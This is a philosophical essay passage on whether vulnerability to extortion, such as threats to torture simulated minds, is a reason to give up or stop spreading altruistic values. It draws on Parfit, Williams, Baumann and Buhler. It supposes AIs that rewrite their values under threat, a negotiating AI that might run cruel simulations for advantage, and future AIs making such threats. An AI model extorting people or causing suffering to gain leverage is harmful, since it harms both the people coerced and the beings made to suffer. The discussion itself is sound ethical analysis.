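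Coercers face limits too. A kidnapper has to capture and guard each victim, and a government can expel only people within its reach. Refugees can spoil a threat by leaving in larger numbers than the coercer intended or by going somewhere else. A threatener that created victims on its own computers wouldn't have these problems, and could add another million victims without capturing anyone.

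## Whether exploitability is a reason to give up a value system

If certain values make people easier to extort, one possible response is to abandon those values. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Holding a certain moral view makes people exploitable.
2. When others exploit them, things go worse by the view's own standard.
3. By that standard, it would therefore be better if nobody held the view.
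4. So we should reject the view.

A value system can make its holders exploitable and still be worth holding by its own standard, because they may still do more good than harm. Suppose an altruist has 100 units of resources and can spare one person from agony with each unit. Extortionists take 40 units, and the altruist uses the other 60 to help 60 people. The altruist also refuses some demands, and the extortionists create 20 victims in response. This leaves 40 fewer people in agony than if the altruist had been indifferent to suffering, in which case nobody would have made the threats but nobody would have received help either. The altruist's concern would have done more harm than good only if the extortionists had created more than 60 victims.

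The bad effects of holding an exploitable value system might outweigh the good ones, since a threatener can create more victims than the target could ever have helped. But rejecting a value system can mean either concluding that it is false or trying to stop holding it. The bad effects of holding it are a reason to try to stop, but they don't show that it is false.

### When it pays to be irrational

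In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examines theories that are "indirectly self-defeating", meaning that people who try to achieve a theory's aims achieve them less well than they would with different motives. One example is the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. Someone who always did this would break promises whenever that benefited them. If others could tell, they would exclude that person from agreements that benefit everyone involved. The theory therefore implies that this person should become trustworthy, if possible. Parfit does not consider this an objection to the theory, because becoming trustworthy would be best for the person.

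He makes a similar point with a case of extortion, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the owner opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner swallows a drug that causes brief madness and tells the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer work on the owner, so the robber can only flee.

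The owner is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that the owner beats the children out of love for them and burns manuscripts out of a wish to preserve them. The robber already knows what the drug does, so these acts don't even help convince him.

Another of Parfit's cases takes place on a desert island, where two people can't deceive each other. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for both. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other man his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in, and by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. One day the threat-fulfiller forgets this and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the threat-fulfiller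 sets off the bomb, killing them both.

Parfit thinks this belief was false, although it was rational for the slave to acquire it. David Gauthier had argued that if a disposition is good for someone to have, it is rational to act on it. In reply, Parfit describes a version in which a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the former slave would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. Supporters of functional decision theory might still defend his refusal, but they would need an argument about what makes an act rational, because a belief isn't true just because holding it once freed a slave.

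An altruist might likewise have good reason to take a drug that made them indifferent to suffering. This would not show that suffering is unimportant, just as the robbery does not show that parents should want their children killed.

### A demon who punishes true beliefs

Parfit also imagines a universe ruled by Satan, who can't change which moral theory is best but ensures that believing it has bad effects by its own standards. If utilitarianism is best, its believers make everyone worse off. If the best theory forbids deceit, coercion and injustice, its believers become more deceitful, coercive and unjust, despite their intentions. People in this universe would do better to give up the best theory and believe something else.

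If being exploitable made a view false, concern for animals could be mistaken while an extortionist was targeting people who care about animals, and become correct again after his arrest.

*Bombs and Coconuts* distinguishes two kinds of reason for believing something. Epistemic reasons are facts that make the belief likely to be true, while practical reasons are benefits of having it. Suppose a demon rewards everyone who believes that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally. The reward gives everyone a practical reason to believe this, but no epistemic reason.

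Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection to Gauthier that also applies here. The argument from exploitability concludes that a view is false by applying the view's own standard. If the view is true, that conclusion must be mistaken, and if the view is false, we have no reason to judge anything by its standard. This objection would not apply if the view contradicted itself, but someone can consistently think that suffering matters most and that there would be less of it if fewer people thought so.

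Parfit does allow that a theory may be refuted if people achieve its aims less well when they all successfully follow it than when none of them do. He calls such theories "directly self-defeating". Suppose ten families each have a child with a 60 per cent chance of being harmed by the same gang. Paying the gang lowers the risk to a family's own child by 50 percentage points, but it also helps the gang expand, which raises the risk to each of the other nine children by 6 points. Parents who put their own child first will pay. If all ten families pay, the risk to each child rises to 64 per cent (60 − 50 + 9 × 6).

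Parfit argues that common-sense morality is directly self-defeating and needs revising. An impartial altruist would count the danger to the other nine children and refuse to pay. The exploitability objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who put their own families first than for people who care equally about everyone's suffering.

### The advice to stop caring

Some people have nevertheless recommended changing one's values as a defence against extortion. In the story about aliens who torture simulated people, Fred loses his job for wanting to surrender and sees an analyst about his nightmares. He tells the analyst that he didn't care about simulations as a teenager, and that he can find no logical inconsistency in General Thud's indifference to them. How much to value them seems to him an arbitrary choice. He also says he would rather the aliens couldn't push him around. The analyst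 gives him a list of steps for changing his preferences and leaves him to decide whether to use it.

Similar advice appears in the 2010 discussion. The contributor who proposed rewarding copies that refuse to release the AI said that negative utilitarians, whom this defence wouldn't protect, should abandon their view by seeking out pleasurable experiences and a more positive outlook. Such experiences could be evidence against the view if they showed someone that happiness is better than they had realised. But then the reason to change would be what they had learned about happiness, not the threat of extortion.

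One reader of the alien story summarised the general argument as a rule of thumb: the farther away something is, the more foolish it is to care about it. Another reader had already described a person with two weeks to live who can earn a dollar by pressing a button that will kill a billion people in China after the person's own death. Someone in that position who cared only about things close at hand would press the button.

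The argument also applies to too many values. Anyone who cares about anything has something to lose. Parfit's robber exploits a parent's love for their children, but few people would conclude that parents should permanently stop loving their children. Anyone who wants to single out concern for distant or simulated suffering needs to show that having this concern is unusually harmful, and even that wouldn't make the concern mistaken.

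A change of values may not achieve what Fred wants either. If he is trying to satisfy whatever preferences he will have in future, he should learn to prefer the universe exactly as it is. But if he is trying to satisfy his present preferences, he wants the torture to stop. Ceasing to care will make him feel better, but the trillion copies will suffer just as much.

His indifference could protect future victims by discouraging other threateners, but only if those threateners believed it was real. When victims take few resources to create, a threat can be worth making even if the target has probably stopped caring. If the threatener carries out the threat and the target really has stopped caring, the victims suffer and have also lost someone who might have tried to rescue them.

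Fred's decision rule may be at fault instead. Another reader pointed out that the story's absurd result depends on two assumptions, that Fred cares about faraway strangers and that he gives in to extortion. He could keep caring about strangers and adopt a policy of refusing extortion, although such policies are riskier for altruists than for people who don't care about the victims.

### Values that are hard to recover

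An agent that changes its values may end up further from its original aims than it intended. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that allies with an AI that wants only thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both change their values to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by the values they now share, the extra thumbtacks they could all make together would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer considered each change an improvement at the time, but it now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

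Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could have prevented this by also making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was bad by its original values. But others may not trust a change of values that the agent can easily reverse, so this safeguard could make the change less useful.

People also find it hard to believe something only because the belief would be convenient. Parfit gives the example of a fatally ill person who pays a hypnotist to make them believe they are healthy. The hypnotist must also make them forget the arrangement, or they would know the belief was false. If a whole society gave up a moral theory in this way, its members might not think to return to it when circumstances changed.

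Altruists who trained themselves not to care about simulated minds might remain indifferent long after the threat of extortion had ended, when they could safely have helped those minds. For a similar problem, Parfit suggests that a few people should keep the original belief, along with evidence of how everyone else lost it. But those few people would then be the obvious targets for extortion.

### Anti-realists and designers

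The argument may seem stronger to moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. If Fred's concern for simulations can't be true or false, giving it up wouldn't mean replacing a true belief with a useful one.

But he still needs a standard for deciding what is useful. Miller and colleagues hold that a rational agent should change its values only if it expects this to serve the values it already has. Fred wants the copies to stop suffering and also wants the aliens to stop pushing him around. If Fred cares more about his independence, an anti-realist may have no grounds for calling his change of values a mistake. If Fred cares more about the copies, he has reason to change only if doing so would reduce suffering. So an anti-realist can accept the argument in some cases, but only by appealing to something the person already wants.

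Parfit also says that it depends on the nature of morality whether a moral theory can be correct even if nobody should believe it. If morality is a social product, we might, like the political philosopher John Rawls, require a moral theory to be one that everyone ought to accept and publicly acknowledge. A theory implying that nobody should believe it would fail this test, though Parfit leaves open whether the test is right. Suffering-focused views might pass it even if they attract threats now. If everyone accepted such a view and acted on it, they would have little reason to threaten one another with torture.

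Someone designing an artificial agent can reasonably ask which values would be most useful for it to have. A designer who cared greatly about suffering might make a contract-negotiating AI indifferent to simulated torture, so that other parties couldn't extort it by threatening to simulate torture. The designer would still think torture matters. But the AI might run cruel simulations itself if they helped it negotiate. And if the designer could overrule the AI, other parties could threaten the designer instead.

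A designer who cared only about making an agent hard to exploit might lose the goal the agent was built to pursue. Miller and colleagues imagine a world in which many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. Each can gain a slight advantage by replacing a little more of its original goal with values that influence other AIs. Unless they can agree to stop, the survivors give up almost everything they originally cared about.

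### Refusing to do the threatener's dirty work

People who want to keep their concern for suffering might instead limit what they are willing to do about it. An agent-relative constraint forbids certain acts, such as killing innocent people, even to stop others from committing more of them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example for discussing such constraints in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let Jim kill one of them and says he will free the other nineteen if Jim accepts. Otherwise, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

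Williams says utilitarians will think it obvious that Jim should shoot, because they hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. This "negative responsibility", as he calls it, leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns against reading the story as a simple counterexample to utilitarianism, since Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He objected to how utilitarians reach that answer, because they let other people's projects determine their decisions almost without limit, whatever their own deepest commitments. An agent that makes decisions this way would also be easy to extort.

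Williams's captain was going to have the villagers shot anyway, so he isn't extorting Jim. He would be if he wanted one particular villager dead, wanted a foreigner to take the blame, and threatened the other nineteen only to pressure Jim. But if he knew that Jim would never kill an innocent person, he would have no reason to make the threat. Jim's constraint against killing works like a policy of refusing threats, and it may be more believable than most such policies, because Jim would have a reason to refuse even if refusing deterred nobody.

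The constraint must apply to Jim's own conduct. If he only wanted to minimise the number of murders, he would commit one to prevent nineteen. Parfit mentions Cardinal Newman's belief that a single minor sin is worse than the most extreme agony of all mankind. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of sins, whoever committed them, would sin once to stop a threatener from leading others into two equally serious sins.

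A constraint against killing doesn't protect Jim from demands for money. If the captain asks for $1,000 to spare the nineteen, Jim breaks no rule by paying. If he cares about them as much as a utilitarian does, and has equally good other uses for the money, he will be willing to pay as much as the utilitarian would. The captain can then use the money to hire a less scrupulous foreigner. Jim could adopt a rule against ever paying such people, but this would be an ordinary refusal policy, and the villagers would bear the risk that the captain ignored it.

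Jim might go further than Williams and give less weight to any harm that other people choose to inflict. In an earlier example, an altruist would give up as many as 20 units of resources to remove a 10 per cent chance that a threatener would create 200 victims. If the altruist gave deliberate harm by others a tenth of the weight of harm from disease, this limit would fall to 2 units. But the threatener could restore it to 20 by threatening to create 2,000 victims. The altruist would also do much less to protect people from murderers who made no demands.

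People who refuse to do wrong while others bring about something worse may also seem to care more about their own moral purity than about the victims. Williams discusses this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. In his book with Smart, he answers the similar charge that Jim would be squeamish to refuse. Jim's reluctance expresses his belief that killing the villager would be wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

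A person's concern for their own conduct can also give threateners something new to exploit. Parfit imagines a man whose enemy knows he would consider moral corruption worse than most injuries. The enemy threatens to kill the man's children unless he performs an obscene act on film. The enemy can then use the film to threaten the man's career, and the man helps him commit minor crimes to protect his career. Parfit thinks the man ought to let his enemy make the film, even though he knows he will later act wrongly as a result. The enemy enjoys making the man do what he believes is wrong, and couldn't get that pleasure from someone who didn't care how he behaved.

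## Whether exploitability is a reason not to spread a value system

Exploitability could make it harmful to spread a value system, though it doesn't make the values false. Each convert brings resources to the movement, which makes it a more attractive target for extortion but also better able to resist.

*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) argues for widening the range of beings that receive moral consideration, because many sentient beings suffer serious harms without it. But teaching people to care about a new kind of being also lets others extort them by threatening to harm it. Some supporters of moral circle expansion accept that future agents might create and torture beings that a rival cares about. They still favour expansion, partly because agents who don't care about such beings might also make them suffer, as workers or experimental subjects.

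### Baumann's two-sided argument

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers targets that share values with other powerful agents. Agents with the same concern can retaliate together against anyone who threatens it. A threatener who shares the concern would also hurt itself by carrying out the threat. Allies needn't agree about everything, as long as they care about what is under threat.

Spreading a value has the disadvantage of making threateners more likely to target it instead of someone else's. Baumann thinks shared values may provide a weak argument for moral advocacy, but he leaves open whether the benefit outweighs this disadvantage.

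Spreading an exploitable value system could be especially counterproductive for people who want to prevent suffering. A threatener that would otherwise extort art lovers by threatening to burn paintings may threaten torture instead if altruists become the more profitable target. The number of threats would stay the same, but someone would now suffer when the threatener carried one out.

A rough calculation suggests that the danger is greatest when a value's holders control about half of all resources. Suppose the total pressure from threats is proportional to the share of resources that the holders control, multiplied by the share that everyone else controls. The first share is what threateners could gain, and the second belongs to people who could carry out a threat without harming something they care about. The product is about 0.01 when the holders control 1 per cent of resources, 0.21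 at 30 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent, then falls back to about 0.01 at 99 per cent.

On these assumptions, advocates who expect to convince only 30 per cent of people have more reason to worry than those who expect to convince nearly everyone. But even a single holdout could be dangerous if it had enough resources to threaten the whole movement.

### Comparing a small movement with a large one

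The effect of punishment is easier to see with a single threatener. Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of resources, each of which can spare one person from agony. A small movement is one group with 10 units, and a large movement is 30 such groups with 300 units between them.

The threatener demands a tenth of the movement's resources, which is 1 unit from the small movement or 30 from the large one. If the movement refuses, the threatener loses 1 unit by carrying out the threat, plus whatever the movement destroys in retaliation. The table shows how likely the movement must be to comply for the threat to be worth making.

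| What the movements can destroy in retaliation | Small movement | Large movement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 3% |
| As much as the threatener demanded | 67% | 51% |
| Small: nothing; large: 60 units | 50% | 67% |
| Small: nothing; large: 12 units, because only a fifth of its groups take part | 50% | 30% |

If neither movement can retaliate, growth makes a movement a much more attractive target, because the threatener risks 1 unit for a chance of gaining 30. Retaliation in proportion to the demand narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The large movement becomes the less attractive target only if the power to punish grows sufficiently faster than the prize. It must be able to destroy more than 29 units if the small movement can't punish at all, and more than 59 if the small movement can destroy 1 unit.

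Power might grow this quickly if a movement has to reach a certain size before it can influence laws or pay for a police force. The result also reverses if the threatener can collect from only one group but all 30 retaliate. It would then risk 31 units to gain 1, so the chance of payment would have to exceed 97 per cent.

Members of a large movement may also leave it to others to pay. If each of the 30 groups independently has a 90 per cent chance of paying, all of them will pay only about 4 per cent of the time, so a threatener that insists on full payment will usually not get it. A threatener that accepts partial payment will collect 27 units on average.

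Groups that care only about preventing suffering, and could all do equally good work with their resources, wouldn't mind which of them gave up resources. Groups are tempted to free-ride when they want to keep resources for other purposes. A movement of wholehearted altruists might therefore be easier to extort collectively, but its members would also be more willing to contribute to punishing extortionists. Half-committed converts make the movement less reliable both at giving in to extortion and at punishing it.

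The harm from carrying out a threat depends on whether the threat grows with the prize. Suppose the threatener can create 20 victims with each unit it spends. If it spends 1 unit in either case, it creates twice as many victims as the number of people the small movement could otherwise help, but only a fifteenth of the number the large movement could help. But a larger prize can justify a larger threat. With a 50 per cent chance of payment and no retaliation, the threatener could break even by spending 1 unit on victims to threaten the small movement or 30 to threaten the large one. The large movement would then face 600 new victims, again twice as many people as it could help.

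If the prize, the threats and the movement's good works all grow in proportion, spreading the value makes its overall effect 30 times as large, whether that effect is good or bad. But the good works may grow more slowly. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, suggests that convincing a small minority could achieve much of the benefit, because there are easy ways to reduce suffering. For example, stunning animals before slaughter and basic welfare laws prevent a great deal of suffering in societies that care fairly little about animals. If the benefits level off while the prize keeps growing, further converts may eventually do more harm than good. Baumann doesn't draw this conclusion and is mildly optimistic about advocacy.

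### Whether competition selects against concern for suffering

Concern for suffering may have trouble spreading even if nobody threatens its holders. In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler (2023) argues that competition to settle space could select against this concern.

Buhler compares two groups of space settlers. Positive utilitarians value pleasure and disvalue nothing, while people with humane values also disvalue suffering. Each group has a "disvalue penalty", which is how much bad, by its own standards, it would be responsible for if it created as much good as it could. If humane settlers would cause 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value, their penalty is 2/10. They have reason to slow down, look for safer methods or question whether to settle space at all. The positive utilitarians' penalty is zero, so they can expand without these worries.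 Groups that care even more about suffering have a higher penalty, and Buhler expects them to fall further behind.

Humane settlers could try to expand first and worry about suffering later. Buhler replies that they can't postpone every precaution. They would need to prepare for conflicts before meeting other agents, and during the expansion they would need to avoid using programs that suffer. They could also join the positive utilitarians and push for more caution, but this would slow the project, so the positive utilitarians might force them out.

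Readers questioned how strong this selection would be. One pointed out that biological and cultural evolution produce very diverse results even under strong, similar pressures. Another replied that it is easy to predict that species in a rainforest will be selfish, even if it is hard to predict which species will live there. A third cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that long-term success depends on creating knowledge, which requires a society open to criticism. Such a society would also make moral progress, so it might come to care about suffering.

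Another commenter observed that religious people devote much effort to activities that aren't meant to help them survive, yet seem to have more children. The commenter also asked why selection hadn't already removed concern for suffering. Buhler answered that people in rich countries can currently survive with almost any values, but that this unusual period probably won't last. Buhler is still deeply uncertain about how important the effect is.

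In this argument, the humane settlers fall behind in expansion because they are cautious, and they would do so even if nobody threatened them. Extortion could put them further behind, since concessions and defences both use resources they could have spent on expansion.

Suppose the two groups start with equal resources. The positive utilitarians' resources grow by 10 per cent a decade and the humane settlers' by 9 per cent. After 50 decades, the humane settlers have 39 per cent of the total. If extortion reduces their growth to 8 per cent, they have 29 per cent. The difference would be smaller if threateners also extorted the positive utilitarians, who can lose pleasure they already have or expect.

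But the humane settlers become a less valuable target as their share shrinks. Maxime Riché commented that if agents who care about suffering control fewer resources, conflicts may cause less suffering. Buhler agreed that this seems right if the agents in power are roughly indifferent to suffering, but pointed out that such agents could still cause it by accident or as a by-product. If they came to value suffering, every kind of suffering would become more likely.

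Altruists who stopped spreading their values to avoid extortion would face a similar trade-off. Threateners would have less reason to create victims, but fewer people would try to prevent suffering that nobody intended. Stopping therefore makes sense only if threats are likely to cause more suffering than indifference would.

### Alternatives to silence

Advocates could spread disapproval of extortion along with concern for suffering. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann argues that most agents have reason to support measures against extortion, because it destroys value overall and they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them. An agent confident that it will only make threats and never receive them has no such reason.

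Punishment by outsiders might protect small movements more than large ones. In the earlier example, suppose the movement can't retaliate, but outsiders always destroy 10 units of the threatener's resources if it carries out its threat. Threatening the small movement would then be worthwhile only if the chance of payment exceeded 92 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the large movement. To protect both, outsiders would need to punish larger demands more severely.

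Baumann notes that people who condemn extortion may still accept threats made in retaliation. They might punish someone who tortured simulated people for money but excuse someone who did it in revenge. Disapproval of torture itself would cover both cases, so advocates have reason to spread it along with disapproval of extortion.

Another option is to reduce hostility instead of increasing concern. *The hidden complexities of "moral circles"* suggests that preventing hatred of animals and other vulnerable beings may matter more than making people care about them, because these beings may be easier to harm than to help. Preventing hatred could reduce the number of people willing to carry out threats, and it wouldn't make anyone easier to extort. Similarly, DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* mentions arguing against pure retribution, the idea that making wrongdoers suffer is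 good in itself. Someone who rejected pure retribution could still support punishments that deter extortion.

The same essay on moral circles warns that "trolls" might hurt animals because they enjoy violating other people's moral norms. A troll who hurts animals for fun could easily become an extortionist. Targets would have less reason to doubt a troll's threats, because the troll would enjoy carrying them out. Advocacy that makes concern for animals a marker of one political side could create more trolls.

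Advocates might also promote more moderate versions of their values. But as the earlier example of concessions illustrated, giving suffering less weight makes a suffering-focused target concede less only if the target comes to prefer using its resources for something other than preventing suffering.

Moderation could also allow more suffering that has nothing to do with threats. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding imagines a civilisation that accepts one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of the most sublime happiness. If it created 10^30 beings who each lived for a hundred years, this rule would permit more than 10^28 years of the worst suffering. Vinding therefore recommends widening the moral circle and deepening concern for suffering together. The argument is about large populations, but it shows that a view can permit a great deal of suffering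 even if it gives happiness far less weight than suffering.

Finally, altruists could keep their values private, so that threateners don't know what to threaten. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* similarly argues that changes in behaviour are less likely to provoke a backlash when they are less visible. But people who hide their values will find it harder to recruit others or join a public agreement to punish extortionists. Privacy works better for a small movement that can't retaliate anyway than for a large one whose safety depends on its reputation.

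A movement can also reduce what a threatener could gain, without hiding, by accumulating knowledge instead of money, as Baumann suggests. The threatener may still demand that the movement's researchers stop working or work for the threatener.

### Whether to discuss threats openly

Some people worry that writing about threats of mass suffering could give a future AI the idea of making them. The usual reply is that an AI far more intelligent than humans would think of them anyway. Criminals and authoritarian governments already threaten to torture people's relatives, so threatening digital minds the same way requires little imagination. Secrecy also leaves the problem to a small group of researchers, whose mistakes outsiders can't correct.

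This reply is stronger for the general idea than for details about particular targets. A capable threatener would learn very little from being told that altruists can be extorted, but could use a description of which organisation would give in, to what threat and for how much. The threatener might not be able to work out these facts through intelligence alone.

Open discussion may also create new targets for extortion. Someone who would have ignored a threat to torture simulated minds may take it seriously after reading a persuasive essay arguing that such minds can suffer. This risk exists even if threateners would think of these threats anyway.

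On the other hand, some defences work only if they are public. A refusal policy can't deter a threatener who hasn't heard of it, and potential targets can't agree to defend one another without discussing what they fear. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether advocacy is safe. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann says that spreading his values appears "robustly positive", but that there are reasons it may be less robust than it seems. He doesn't say whether these reasons involve extortion, and he invites interested readers to contact him because his material on them is unpolished.
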